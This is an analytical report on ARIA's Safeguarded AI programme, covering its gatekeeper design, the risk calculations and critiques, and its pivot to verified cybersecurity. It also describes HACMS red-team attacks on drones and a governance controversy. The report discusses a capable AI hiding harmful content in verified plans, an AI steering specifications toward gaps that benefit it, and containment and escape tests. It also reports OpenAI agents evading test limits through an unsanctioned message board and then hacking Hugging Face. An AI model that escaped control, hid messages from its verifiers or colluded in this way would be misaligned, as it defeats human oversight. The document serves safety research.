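- A **verifier** shows that the AI meets the specification, according to the world model, and produces evidence that outsiders can check.

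ARIA called its own version a "gatekeeper". The process was to run roughly as follows:

1. Specialists describe the relevant part of the world in a formal language, with AI assistants suggesting additions. People review every change, much as programmers review each other's code.
2. The people affected decide how much risk is acceptable, and specialists turn their decision into a safety specification.
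3. A more powerful AI, locked in a secure facility, produces a plan or a controller, along with a proof certificate setting out why it meets the specification.
4. A small, separate program checks the certificate.
5. The gatekeeper lets the action through if the certificate passes. Otherwise, a simpler backup controller takes over.

The scheme relies on a proof being easy to check even when it is very hard to find. Dalrymple and colleagues say that a few hundred lines of human-written code can do the checking. Nobody therefore has to trust, or even understand, the AI that found the proof.

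The backup controller allows a series of short proofs to cover a long period. Proving that an AI will run a system safely for a year may be hopeless. In one design that ARIA considered, the verifier has to show, before each action, that the backup could still return the system to safety afterwards. If it cannot show this in time, the backup takes over at once. This is safe because the previous check established that the backup can recover from the present position.

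ARIA's sample specification required a probability of less than 1 in 10,000 that the AI would harm somebody who would have been unharmed if it had done nothing. This is precise, but if doing nothing would cause a blackout, an AI that carelessly allowed the same blackout would meet the specification, because the same people would have suffered anyway. For a power grid, comparing the AI with the engineers and software it replaced would make more sense.

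### A worked example

Suppose an AI plans every half-hour how much electricity a regional power grid will draw from batteries and gas plants. The numbers in this example are invented. The world model covers demand, wind and how power lines fail. The specification requires each plan to have less than a 1 in a million chance of leading to a harmful blackout.

The AI submits a plan with a certificate proving that this probability is at most 4 in 10 million under the model. The checker confirms the proof, and the gatekeeper accepts the plan because 4 in 10 million is below the limit. If the AI could prove only that the probability was at most 2 in a million, the backup controller would take over, perhaps running extra gas plants at greater cost.

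However, the proof applies only to the model. A harmful blackout can happen because the model is right and the small risk it allows for comes true, which has a probability of at most 4 in 10 million. It can also happen when the model is wrong, and the probability of that cannot exceed the chance that the model is wrong in the first place. Adding the two gives:

true risk ≤ proved bound + chance that the model is wrong

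If the model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being wrong, the true risk could be as high as 0.0000004 + 0.001 = 0.0010004, or about 1 in 1,000. That is about a thousand times the limit, and a proof with a bound of zero would only lower it to 0.001.

This is the worst case, because a wrong model will not always cause a blackout. ARIA also planned to monitor systems in use. A monitor can compare measurements from the grid with the model's predictions and switch control to the backup when the two disagree. To bring the total risk back below 1 in a million, the monitor and the backup would together have to prevent harm in more than 99.94% of the cases where the model was wrong.

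The risk that the model is wrong grows with the number of steps. Dalrymple and colleagues consider a system that is certain to meet its specification if the model is right. If the model has at most a chance ε of being wrong at each of n steps, the system will meet the specification in the real world with a probability of at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If ε is 1 in 1,000 and each step lasts half an hour, this minimum probability falls to about 95% over a single day.

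The first number in the sum also became less reliable as the programme developed. Dalrymple and colleagues rank verifiers from level 0, which offers no guarantee, to level 10, which offers a proof short enough for people to read, and say that strong guarantees need at least level 8. ARIA later revised its thesis to accept level 7. A level 7 verifier's estimate would become correct if it could run forever, but there is no guaranteed limit on its error after a shorter run. In the example, 4 in 10 million would then be only an estimate, and the risk could be higher even if the model were perfect. The change was practical, since exact proofs might have been unobtainable, but it gave up much of what set the programme apart from ordinary testing.

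### The technical areas and their budgets

Dalrymple split the programme into three technical areas and designed each to disprove a claim that sceptics made about the approach.

| Technical area | Claim to disprove | Main work | Advertised budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scaffolding (TA1) | Nobody can formally specify safety in the real world | Modelling language, proof checker and software for specialists | £14.2m for the software |
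| Machine Learning (TA2) | Training a provably safe system would cost too much | AI that helps build models, finds proofs and trains controllers | £1m for planning, then £18m |
| Applications (TA3) | Nobody would use such a system | Tests and products for particular industries | £5.4m, then £8.4m |

Innovate UK Business Connect advertised the budget for Scaffolding, which it expected to support three to six teams, and both sums for Applications. The budgets in the table add up to £47m, which leaves £12m of the £59m for the mathematical theory, social scientists studying who should set the limits on risk, and any other costs.

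ARIA wanted applications in which scientists already understood the basics, small errors in the starting data would not ruin the predictions, and existing methods provided a benchmark. It considered areas including electricity grids, mobile phone networks, supply chains and clinical trials. Dalrymple had intended to recruit the applications teams last, but after criticism of the first version of his thesis, he brought their recruitment forward so that they could tell the other researchers what users needed. This was a good decision for a programme without a client, since ARPA-E had also found that it had to plan a route to market early.

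The schedule was still tight. Under ARIA's June 2025 call for proposals, the theorists would finish specifying the modelling language in September 2026, and the software teams would complete their work by August or September 2027. The applications teams had to deliver products or real trials by the end of 2027. They could practise on early versions of the tools, but they would have the finished ones for about four months at most.

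### The secure organisation

ARIA planned to give the whole £18m for machine learning to one non-profit organisation in Britain. It expected the research to be dangerous if successful, because a method for making AI reliably follow any specification would also work with a harmful one. The theory and software in Scaffolding would be open to everyone, but the machine-learning work would be secret. Staff would have to follow strict rules on confidentiality and devices, and the organisation would have to protect its model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model.

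ARIA barred companies and universities from hosting the work directly because it did not expect them to meet its standards of governance and security. Either could set up a separate non-profit with its own board, whose sole mission would be to ensure that decisions about developing and releasing the technology served humanity at large. The organisation also had to find at least £3.6m from other funders, a fifth of what ARIA was offering.

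ARIA first offered £1m to help up to five small teams spend three and a half months writing full proposals. Applicants for the main award had up to 40 pages to answer questions about the organisation and up to 10 for the technical plan. ARIA warned that it "may choose to fund zero teams", and later cancelled this part of the programme.

These precautions were a serious response to the worry that safety research can also help people build or misuse powerful AI. But they created a lot of work for an organisation that did not exist yet. It would have needed a board, a chief executive, first-rate security and leading researchers, and would have had only 2026 and 2027 to do the research. The secrecy also weakened the argument that publicly funded researchers are freer to publish.

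### Can anyone model the real world well enough?

Most published criticism of the approach concerns the world model. *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (Dickson, 2024) argues that mathematical proofs apply to symbols, and that the physical world can rarely be reduced to symbols. Engineers proved that the software on the Perseverance rover's Mars landing craft would not fail because of its own bugs. Their proof did not cover the landing itself, or even a faulty transistor in the computer. Dickson cites an analysis that attributes only about 20% of Mars mission risk to software.

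Biology is harder still. In 2022 researchers simulated 20 minutes in the life of a very simple cell, which was close to the limit of what computers could do. A human body has about 36 trillion cells, most of them far more complicated. Dickson concludes that nobody will be able to prove a new stretch of DNA is harmless any time soon.

Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software-testing tool, argues in *Formal Verification is Overrated* (2024) that the framework only moves the problem, because somebody still has to show that the model matches the world. He would rather spend that time working out directly what might go wrong. The grid example supports him, since nearly all the risk came from the model.

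Nora Ammann, who co-wrote the framework paper and is a technical specialist on ARIA's programme, answered the critics in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025). She argues that a model can be accurate without being exact. For example, it might predict that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees without predicting the exact temperature. Similarly, a model could rule out infection by a virus without simulating the whole body, by rejecting the virus's DNA if any of its proteins might let it enter a human cell. Ammann accepts that such a model would also reject some useful gene therapies.

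The disagreement is about how many plans the gatekeeper would approve if it relied on a cautious model. A model that accounts for every conceivable event is safe but useless, because the gatekeeper would block almost every plan. Hatfield-Dodds commented on Ammann's essay that it was "risible" to claim that cautious models could prove anything worth knowing, and called the whole agenda "vaporware". Another commenter thought this was unfair less than a year after the framework paper, when ARIA and others were funding many projects that would test it. Ammann has the better case on electricity grids, where engineers have plenty of data and long experience of modelling the equipment. Dickson's doubts are more convincing for human bodies and minds.

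Hatfield-Dodds also said that monitoring a system in use would be pointless if there were really a guarantee. This is a fair criticism of the word "guaranteed", but the design needs a monitor because its proofs depend on a model that may be wrong.

Dalrymple and colleagues reply more generally that every approach to AI safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that they at least write theirs down so that others can challenge them. That is an advantage for a regulator. But a proof cannot reveal anything missing from its model, so trials with real users are still useful because they can expose dangers that nobody had thought of.

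Some doubts about the mathematics have proved less serious. Hatfield-Dodds pointed out that even a small modern AI model is far too large to verify. Ammann largely agreed, but said the guarantees would apply to the formal world model, which might contain small neural networks but nothing close to that size. Dickson expected AI to become good at building world models only when it was too late. Ammann replied that AI assistants were improving quickly, citing a test of theorem proving on which scores had risen from 26% to 63% in a year. AI has become much better at mathematics since then. This helps with finding proofs, but a proof cannot correct errors in the world model it relies on.

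A few theorists have argued that safety proofs are impossible in principle. One argument is that nobody can prove a superintelligent AI safe, because it could run any program and no method can verify every program. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'*, from CSER, a Cambridge centre that studies existential risk, replies that engineers need to verify only the programs they use. In *Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence*, Panigrahy and Sharan (2025) define a safe system as one that never makes a false claim, and AGI as a system that always matches or exceeds human ability. They prove that a system people trust to be safe cannot have both properties. ARIA's design avoids this problem because it never requires the AI to match people at everything. When the gatekeeper cannot verify a plan, it switches to the backup, even if a human engineer could see that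 the plan was fine.

### Incomplete specifications and chatbots

A correct proof from an accurate model is of little use if the specification leaves something out. Dalrymple and colleagues discuss a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. Whether advice is harmful depends on who receives it and what they do next, and people disagree about what counts as harm. A simpler measure of harm might work in ordinary conditions but fail once a powerful AI optimises for it, a problem known as Goodhart's law.

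Ammann replies that a specification can list the conditions a system must never enter, without having to capture everything people value. For a grid, these might include overloaded lines and unsafe voltages. AI can also help people correct a draft specification by finding strange cases that it would permit. This works best where engineers already agree on what counts as failure.

The scheme does not cover chatbots. Dickson asks whose mind a developer would have to model to prove that an answer could never mislead anyone, since the user might post it online or use it in a speech. Ammann agrees that the approach is not a promising way to make chatbots safe, because language is too open-ended.

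That is a large concession, since much of the concern about frontier AI involves general-purpose systems that talk to people and act for them. Hatfield-Dodds complains that supporters cite narrow, well-understood fields when asked whether the approach is feasible, and the dangers of advanced AI when asked why it matters. He acknowledges that these are often different people, but his complaint still identifies a gap between what ARIA could demonstrate and what it hoped to achieve.

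Ammann tries to close the gap in two ways. The first is to run critical infrastructure on verified software, which would give a hostile AI or a criminal less to attack and would be valuable however companies behaved. The second is for companies to keep their most dangerous models in isolation and use them to produce many narrow, verified tools. Companies would then have to give up selling direct access to their best models, which is how they make much of their money.

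Even if a very capable AI is isolated, it might hide something harmful in a plan that passes every check. Ammann suggests also proving that the plan is the only correct answer. The AI could then choose only whether to give the answer or withhold it, which leaves no room for a hidden message. This would be hard to arrange on a power grid, where many plans may be acceptable. She suggests the verifier could instead limit how much choice the AI has, though that would give weaker protection.

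### Good focus or too much reliance on one approach?

ARIA focused its money well when it chose this approach. The AI Safety Institute was already working on evaluations, and another £59m for similar work would probably have added less than the first serious attempt at a neglected alternative. Dalrymple and colleagues wanted funders to support a range of methods, from cheap tests to full proofs, and even Hatfield-Dodds thinks formal verification belongs in that range. Safeguarded AI took only a small share of ARIA's budget, so the agency could accept the risk that the approach would fail.

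The programme also had a fairly clear test of success. By the end, an AI system in at least one field had to perform better than existing methods and cope better when things went wrong. A safety score that merely rose as models grew would not have been enough. But a better grid controller would mainly show that AI could run a grid well, and would provide little evidence about whether anyone could control a frontier model that was trying to deceive them.

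The parts of the programme relied too much on each other. The applications needed the machine learning, which needed a modelling language that the theorists were still designing. Roland and Shiman blamed the failure of DARPA's Strategic Computing mainly on attempts to connect inventions that did not yet exist, and ARIA was taking a similar risk. ARIA's risk was slightly smaller, because Dalrymple thought success in any one of the three areas would be valuable. Yet ARIA planned to give about 30% of the budget to a single new organisation, whereas IARPA usually pays several competing teams.

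ARIA had good reasons to make a single award. Several secure organisations would each have needed their own board, staff and defences, and a share of £18m might have been too little to attract leading researchers. ARIA could have avoided much of this expense by starting smaller. Two or three teams could have used existing AI models and verification tools to plan a small grid on paper, while the grid's usual operators stayed in control.

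Such a trial would have needed little secrecy and would have shown how often the world model was wrong. If the chance of an error really were 1 in 1,000 every half-hour, the teams would have seen about 17 errors in a year, enough to judge whether a proof was worth having.

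## Why ARIA redirected Safeguarded AI

In November 2025, shortly before applications closed, ARIA cancelled the £18m award that would have set up a secure non-profit for Safeguarded AI's machine-learning research. Over the next six months it also dropped the second phase of applications funding, appointed a new director and rewrote the programme thesis. Safeguarded AI kept its £59m budget and will still end in December 2027, but its first practical goal is now secure software instead of safely controlled power grids.

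### Stopping the £18m award

David Dalrymple, who was still the programme director, explained the decision in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025). Every frontier model of the previous year, four or five in a row, had been more capable than he expected, and tests by METR, which measures what AI models can do, had shown the same thing. Under the original plan, the non-profit would have spent two years developing AI that could build world models and find proofs. Dalrymple now thought ordinary frontier models would soon do much of this anyway.

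The competition accounted for 30% of the programme's budget, and Dalrymple had not realised that he could halt it so late. He mentioned to Nora Ammann, the programme's technical specialist, and to ARIA's chief technology officer that he would probably choose no winner. The technology officer asked why they did not stop at once. Dalrymple quickly agreed, and so did Ilan Gur, then the chief executive, when they called him.

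ARIA could have made the decision sooner. As planned (ARIA, 2025), the main competition opened in June 2025, about halfway through the year of surprises that Dalrymple described. ARIA had paid small teams to prepare proposals, so an earlier halt would have saved money and work.

### How additionality changes the sums

Dalrymple's reasoning depends on additionality. The award was worth making only if it raised the chance of success enough to justify the cost:

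expected gain = value of success × (chance with the grant − chance without it)

The following numbers are invented. Suppose that AI able to produce reliable safety proofs would be worth £200m to the public. When ARIA designs the programme, hardly anyone else is working on the problem, so the chance of success is 10% without the grant and 50% with it. The grant's expected gain is £200m × 0.40 = £80m, more than four times its £18m cost.

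Frontier models then improve, and the chance that somebody succeeds without the grant rises to 45%. If the chance with the grant is still 50%, the expected gain falls to £200m × 0.05 = £10m, which is £8m less than the cost. The research is as valuable and as likely to succeed as before, but the grant is now a bad use of public money. To break even, the grant would have to raise the chance of success by nine percentage points.

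This result depends on the assumption that better models help everyone except the funded team. If the team could use the same models to raise its own chance to 70%, the expected gain would be £50m and the award would still be worthwhile. Dalrymple was in effect betting that the two chances had moved close together. That is plausible for general skills such as finding proofs, which AI companies want anyway, but less so for specialised work such as modelling a power grid.

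The example also treats success by an AI company as equal to success by the non-profit. But ARIA had required the non-profit to have strict security and an independent board, whereas a company that develops the same abilities may sell them without those safeguards. Dalrymple explained that the market would supply the technical skills, but he did not address whether it would also supply the governance.

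### From power grids to cybersecurity

Early in 2026, ARIA cancelled the second applications phase, for which it had advertised £8.4m. It let the first-phase teams finish and considered extending a few of their projects. One team, led by the start-up HASH, had interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains, built mathematical models of the chains and identified the most promising uses for AI. This groundwork is useful but still far from an AI system that runs a supply chain with a proof of safety.

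The applications were supposed to demonstrate a safer way to give people access to powerful AI. Customers would have received verified plans or controllers from a gatekeeper instead of using a general-purpose model directly. The plan made most sense if companies might withhold their most dangerous models from the public. ARIA now said that rapid progress had falsified the hypothesis that "high-risk dual-use AI might not be made openly available" (dual-use AI can serve both good and harmful purposes).

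"Falsified" is a little strong, since a company can still restrict its next model to selected customers. But the basic point is sound, because a gatekeeper on the power grid does not stop a criminal from using a capable model elsewhere.

Ammann then took over as programme director, and Dalrymple became a technical adviser. According to ARIA, Ammann had effectively been running the programme alongside him. Her appointment preserved knowledge of the programme, but it also meant that one of the original approach's main defenders was rethinking the programme.

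In its thesis of May 2026, ARIA gave another reason for the change. The first version of the programme had aimed to build agreement that powerful AI should be deployed only through gatekeepers, and timely international agreement now looked less likely. This reason is weaker than it seems, because Dalrymple had always assumed that countries and companies would refuse to cooperate at first, and the demonstrations were supposed to change their minds. A better argument is that if AI is advancing faster than expected, a demonstration at the end of 2027 may come too late to persuade anyone.

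The main changes were as follows. ARIA also renumbered the technical areas, so "TA2", which used to mean machine learning, now means applications.

| Part of the programme | First design | Since May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Tooling (formerly Scaffolding) | Tools to verify AI that controls physical systems | An extra £18m, and tools for software, hardware, groups of AI agents and scientific models |
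| Machine learning | £18m for one secure non-profit | Cancelled |
| Applications | Power grids, supply chains, clinical trials and similar systems | £20m call for cybersecurity, with other fields possibly to follow |

ARIA therefore broadened the tools and narrowed the first applications. Ammann compares the ambition for the tools to the relational model of 1970, the theory behind most of today's business databases. The theorists want a common language for systems that combine software with physical processes and have both random and deterministic parts. The software teams want a shared store where a claim can be required to come with a checked proof, so that many AI agents can build on one another's work without having to trust it. Other teams are developing ways for people to review the specifications and assumptions, which need more human attention as AI takes over the proofs.

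The new structure fixes one serious flaw in the first design, which would have given the applications teams only about four months with the finished tools. The cybersecurity teams can start with existing tools, but this also removes a test of ARIA's own toolkit, because the teams could succeed without using it. The thesis lists nearly 40 possible uses for AI-assisted verification, from medical devices to epidemiology, but a list of potential users does not provide a client.

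It is hard to see how everything fits within £59m. The original £14.2m for software, the £18m transfer, £1m for preparing proposals, £5.4m for the first applications phase and £20m for cybersecurity add up to £58.6m. That would leave £0.4m for the social scientists and for the theorists, who have had at least 18 grants, according to ARIA. Presumably ARIA spent less than it advertised on something, or some of the £18m went into the cybersecurity call.

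### The £20m call

ARIA opened the call on 20 May 2026, arguing that AI was making cyberattacks cheaper and putting them within reach of more people. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had found 22 vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser in two weeks. Claude Mythos Preview, a later Anthropic model, had found a flaw that had survived for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Patching flaws one at a time may not keep attackers out, because a single missed flaw can be enough to let them in. A proof can rule out a whole class of flaws at once. For example, if a proof shows that a program never writes outside its own memory, attackers can't use that kind of error against it, provided the proof's assumptions hold.

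Such proofs used to need years of expert labour. ARIA is betting that AI can now do most of the searching, while a small program checks the result. ARIA cites a benchmark of 12,504 programming tasks, each with a formal specification. Off-the-shelf models wrote code and proved it correct for 82% of the tasks in Dafny, a language designed for verification, but for only 44% and 27% in two other languages. Those results date from 2025, so newer models would probably do better. However, a team protecting a real system would also have to write the specification, which the benchmark supplies.

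ARIA planned to pay three to six "blue teams" £2.5m to £3.5m each to build and verify security software, and one independent "red team" £2m to £3m to attack it. They work in eight-week cycles:

1. The blue teams spend six weeks building and verifying a component, while the red team watches and prepares its attacks.
2. The red team spends a week trying to break every system.
3. The blue teams spend a week studying the results and agreeing the next target with ARIA.

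A blue team might verify the software that decides which devices can join a private network, or the program that engineers use to log in to remote machines. ARIA is also interested in protecting the servers that run AI models, and in verifying proof checkers, because AI will search relentlessly for any bug that lets a false proof pass.

The short cycles let ARIA raise its ambitions as AI improves, which should make the thesis less likely to go out of date again. ARIA also set terms to encourage adoption. Teams own the software they build but must publish the specifications and proofs. If a team has taken no steps to put its work to use within 12 months of finishing, ARIA can reassign the commercial rights or require the team to release the software.

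ARIA's estimate of the benefits is much less convincing. ARIA puts the worldwide cost of cyberattacks at several trillion pounds a year and attributes 30–40% of that to attacks that do not rely on tricking people or tampering with suppliers. It concludes that a robust defence would be worth at least £1 trillion a year. But that is roughly the value of fixing all the world's vulnerable software, so it is little help in estimating what a £20m call would add.

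The first teams were due to start on 1 September 2026. By mid-November, ARIA had not named them and promised an announcement "in the coming months", so there are no results to judge yet. It had also reopened the call to more blue teams. Innovate UK Business Connect gave a deadline of 31 October for this second round and a decision date of 30 November, and warned that ARIA might make no awards. A team chosen then would have about 11 months left after signing its contract, enough for five or six cycles.

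### The HACMS experiment

The best evidence for the new focus comes from High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS), a DARPA programme once led by Kathleen Fisher, now ARIA's chief executive. *The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017) describes how the programme tested whether formal verification could protect real vehicles from hackers.

DARPA first gave professional attackers six weeks with the unmodified vehicles, including their source code and documents. The attackers found serious weaknesses in every vehicle. They commanded a small quadcopter drone in mid-flight to ignore its operator, crashed the operator's computer and took control of the drone.

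The researchers then replaced much of the drone's software with code written in restricted programming languages that rule out many common errors. They proved that the whole system never misuses memory, that it ignores any message that is malformed or comes from an unauthorised sender, and that it eventually acts on every valid message it receives. The attackers had another six weeks with the new version and full knowledge of its design, but could not break in.

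The second round of tests was harder and included Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter that can also carry pilots. Few real vehicles run only verified software, so the researchers added an ordinary, unverified camera program to the drone. They separated it from the critical software with seL4, a small operating-system core that its designers had proved correct, and Boeing set up the helicopter in a similar way. This time the attackers began with full control of the unverified software, but after six weeks they had not escaped from it or disturbed either aircraft's flight. In one test they attacked the drone from the inside while it was flying, which destroyed the camera program but did not affect the flight controls. The helicopter's safety pilot noticed no difference in how it handled.

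This evidence is unusually good for a research programme, because the attackers knew the system thoroughly and had already beaten the original versions. However, it comes from people who ran or oversaw the work, and six weeks without a break-in does not show that the system is secure against every attacker. The tests also left out physical access and assumed that the hardware worked correctly, and the proofs could not prevent someone from jamming the drone's radio.

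The labour required was the biggest obstacle to using formal verification more widely. seL4 has about 10,000 lines of code, but proving it correct took 480,000 lines of proof and 11 person-years of work, on top of the two person-years spent designing and writing it. Fisher and colleagues thought it unlikely that all software would ever be verified to that standard, and recommended concentrating on components that protect the rest of a system.

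They also found it harder to verify existing code than to write the code and the proof together. This matters for ARIA because power and water systems depend on old software that operators cannot easily replace. One answer is to add a verified component at the system's boundary. In November 2025, Dalrymple's leading idea was a verified firewall for the connections between such systems. Many of those connections used to run over dedicated wires and now cross the internet.

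Proofs about software still depend on assumptions. Researchers testing compilers, which turn code into machine instructions, found bugs even in CompCert, a compiler its designer had proved correct. The bugs were in a part the proof did not cover and in the description of the hardware, and the researchers found none in the verified core. Critics of the first Safeguarded AI design expected the same problem with world models of power grids and human bodies. But a processor is much easier to describe than a human body, so cybersecurity is a better place to try the approach.

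ARIA's tests look weaker than those of HACMS in one respect, because its red team will have one week to attack several systems at once, while the HACMS red team had six weeks in each round. The team can prepare while it watches the software being built, and AI will speed up its work. Even so, at least one much longer attack at the end would make a claim of success far more believable.

### Will others pay for verified software anyway?

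ARIA cancelled the machine-learning award because it expected frontier AI companies to develop the same abilities. Its new focus raises a similar question, because investors are already funding companies that use AI to prove software safe. TrustList's *&Truth raises $70m seed to prove code safe with AI-built proofs* describes a company founded in early 2026 by the computer scientists Clark Barrett and Ilya Sergey and a business partner. Its first funding round was nearly as large as the whole budget of Safeguarded AI. *Anthropic’s Series A lead investor, Jaan Tallinn, backs Sequent* (Dina, 2026) reports a $2.2m investment in a London start-up whose AI tool searches for proofs that software obeys its safety rules.

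Governments also fund related work. DARPA, for example, has awarded millions of dollars in prizes for AI systems that find and repair software flaws, though repairing known flaws does not prove that no others remain.

In its call, ARIA cites growing investment in this kind of AI as a sign that the approach is feasible, but that investment also suggests public money may be less necessary. ARIA's standard is that a programme should aim for something "unlikely to be achieved without ARIA's intervention", and AI-assisted proofs of commercial software may soon fail that test.

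There is still a reasonable case for the call. Investors want products they can sell, so they may neglect open specifications that competitors can reuse, or components for water companies with little money and very old equipment. ARIA could strengthen this case by asking every new applicant why a private investor would not fund the project, and turning down those without a good answer. The rolling deadlines make this easy.

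### Good management or a retreat?

ARIA managed the redirection better than DARPA managed most of its work in the 1980s. DARPA let Strategic Computing fade from view without admitting failure. ARIA cancelled the centrepiece of Safeguarded AI before spending the £18m, published its reasons within weeks and left the existing tooling contracts in place. Unusually for a director, Dalrymple gave up the part of the programme meant to build his gatekeeper.

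It is less clear whether the new programme is still AI safety research. ARIA originally said the gatekeeper would make other AI agents less dangerous. The revised programme uses AI agents to verify software and other critical systems. *Davidad's Provably Safe AI Architecture*, written by a supporter, presented the first thesis as the most credible alternative to building ever larger models of today's kind, but a verified firewall could not be described that way.

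Ammann's thesis also includes an assumption that the original programme was designed to avoid: that frontier models will "remain reasonably steerable through 2030". ARIA lists this as an open question, because the help it can get from AI depends on how reliable and well-behaved the models are. The programme therefore now relies partly on other people's success in making AI safe. A proof checker protects against bad proofs, but it cannot detect whether an AI assistant has steered people towards a specification with a gap that benefits the AI.

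The toolkit may also speed up AI development. Dalrymple told ARIA that frontier companies were eager for difficult new tasks to train their models on, and could use the open-source tools to improve formal reasoning. He called this a win-win. Proof checkers give better feedback than ordinary tests, which a model can learn to pass without solving the problem. But ARIA had planned to keep its machine-learning research secret because a successful method could be dangerous, and it now hopes that AI companies will train their next models with its tools. A programme that presents itself as safety research should explain why the benefits outweigh that risk.

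However, the first design was less promising than its supporters hoped, because success on a power grid would have shown little about how to control a deceptive model. The cybersecurity call also keeps Ammann's earlier idea of running critical infrastructure on verified software, and its benefits do not depend on AI companies agreeing to use a gatekeeper.

On balance, ARIA was right to cancel the £18m award, but the replacement is a retreat from the programme's original purpose. It protects people from some of the harm that AI could do, but leaves work on the AI's own behaviour mostly to others. The second HACMS test suggests how ARIA could still serve part of that purpose. DARPA's attackers started inside an isolated part of the aircraft's computer and could not get out. A blue team could put a highly capable AI model in the same position, give it every incentive to escape, and test whether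 verified software can contain it.

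## The resignation of ARIA's chair and ties to AI companies

Such a containment test would need a highly capable AI model, and only a few companies have one. ARIA therefore has to deal with the companies whose products its safety programmes are about. Supporters of public funding argue that publicly funded researchers are freer to publish findings those companies would dislike. That argument became harder to defend in September 2026, when ARIA's chair took a job at the AI company Anthropic.

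### Clifford's move to Anthropic

Matt Clifford became ARIA's first chair in July 2022. He later advised Keir Starmer, then prime minister, on AI and drew up the government's AI action plan, according to Chemistry World's *Aria chair steps aside after conflict of interest concerns*. He took a full-time post at Anthropic as managing director for international affairs. The Stack reported that he would lead the company's work with governments outside North America, as part of a policy team of 70. Those governments include Britain's, which funds ARIA.

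According to McDonald (2026), the science minister, officials learned of the plan on 31 July. They decided that Clifford could hold both posts under conditions they agreed in August with the department's most senior civil servant. Clifford would withdraw from decisions that could be considered to benefit Anthropic, and nobody was to use what he learned at ARIA to the company's advantage.

The news became public on 2 September. Figueiredo (2026) reported in *UK research agency chair to step down amid concerns over Anthropic role* that Anthropic had said the new role would not conflict with his work at ARIA. But Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, wrote to the AI minister on 4 September that the arrangement created "a clear conflict of interest". In her letter, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (House of Commons, 2026), she asked what assessment officials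 had made and how they would keep commercially valuable information from reaching Anthropic. She also asked whether a conflict could ever be too serious to manage through recusal (withdrawing from particular decisions).

Clifford decided to resign on 6 September and announced it the next day, saying he did not want the new job to become a distraction. The Guardian reported that pressure from senior MPs had forced him out. Stan (2026), in *Matt Clifford quits ARIA*, observed that the same facts fit both accounts. Jones (2026), in *Matt Clifford resigns as Aria chair over Anthropic role*, reported that the business and science secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, asked him to stay until 6 November to allow time to find a replacement. He was therefore due to hold both posts for another two months.

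As of early December, the government does not appear to have named a successor or confirmed that Clifford left on schedule, so ARIA may be without a permanent chair while it recruits its next programme directors.

### The safeguards and the limits of recusal

McDonald wrote to Onwurah on 18 September and listed five conditions for the transition:

- Clifford should withdraw from discussions and decisions that could influence the AI sector in ways that might give Anthropic a disproportionate benefit, even indirectly.
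- He should not let information from ARIA be used to Anthropic's advantage, and ARIA should not share sensitive information about the company or the AI sector inappropriately.
- ARIA should agree no partnerships with Anthropic, and Clifford should stay out of any papers or discussions about possible ones.
- He should not use his position, or appear to use it, to support Anthropic's interests, fundraising or public profile.
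- He should consider whether Anthropic's public positions might conflict with his duties as chair, and raise any concerns early.

ARIA had to report to the department every two weeks on any use of these safeguards, and its chief executive, Kathleen Fisher, had to brief the whole board.

The ban on partnerships was the firmest condition, because ARIA could apply it without relying on Clifford's judgement. It also meant that for two months ARIA could not make a new agreement with Anthropic, even if a safety programme needed one. ARIA already had a commercial licence with the company, according to Stan, citing a report in Sifted. Anthropic said that an ethical wall, a barrier between people with conflicting duties, had kept Clifford out of the licence talks. McDonald did not mention the licence.

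Recusal works well when a decision has an obvious beneficiary. If the board discusses buying more access to Claude, the chair can leave the room and the board can record it in the minutes. The beneficiaries of much of ARIA's AI work are less obvious. About a third of its research spending in 2025–26 went to AI hardware and mathematics for safe AI, and cheaper hardware could save money for Anthropic and all its rivals. It is hard to say whether that benefit would be "disproportionate", and Clifford would often have been the first to decide. Reading the word broadly would have kept him out of much of ARIA's work, but reading it narrowly would have let him take part in decisions worth a lot to his employer.

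Recusal also does not address ideas that never reach the board. A programme director might drop a plan to look for faults in Claude because the chair works for Anthropic, and the chair would then have no decision to withdraw from. There is no sign that this happened, but it would leave little trace.

Recusal also cannot remove what a chair already knows. After four years, Clifford presumably knew roughly which start-ups and methods ARIA considered promising. He can keep documents confidential, but nobody can easily check whether that knowledge affects his advice at Anthropic, even after his resignation. McDonald also did not say when Clifford and Anthropic began to talk, so the conflict may have started some time before the safeguards did.

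McDonald never directly answered Onwurah's question about whether some conflicts are too serious for recusal, although he asked officials to look at ways of strengthening the process. The answer should be yes, and Clifford's conflict was one of them. A chair represents the whole agency, as Clifford did when he defended its independence over climate cooling, and cannot withdraw from that part of the job. The government could rule that nobody employed by a frontier AI company may chair ARIA. This would do little harm, because plenty of people who understand research and investment do not work for one. A similar ban on programme directors with any industry experience would do much more harm.

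### The call for research on groups of AI agents

ARIA has a longer relationship with Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, which became one of ARIA's activation partners in October 2024. ARIA (2024) said that the laboratory would help it identify projects and give researchers "access, insights, and connectivity", and that the partnership had no funded component.

In June 2026 the two organisations jointly offered up to $10m for research on multi-agent safety, which concerns the risks that arise when many AI agents interact. Their partners were Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic funder, and the Cooperative AI Foundation, a charity that supports research on cooperation between AI systems. Google.org, Google's charitable arm, also supported the funding call.

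Google DeepMind's *Investing in multi-agent AI safety research* (2026) points out that most safety evaluations examine one model at a time. Agents built by different organisations may soon negotiate and trade with one another, and a group of them may behave in ways that tests of each agent would not reveal. They might collude, for example, or set off a sudden burst of economic activity that nobody intended. The call has four priorities:

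- realistic test environments, such as virtual marketplaces
- the ways in which abilities and failures emerge in networks of agents
- the protocols that agents use to prove their identity, build a reputation and make commitments
- methods for monitoring and controlling large numbers of agents in use

An incident the following month made the subject look more urgent. According to Onwurah's House of Commons letter, several OpenAI agents got round the limits of a test by communicating through an unsanctioned message board, then hacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models and data. Those agents all came from one company, but the call focuses on agents controlled by different organisations, which may be harder to supervise.

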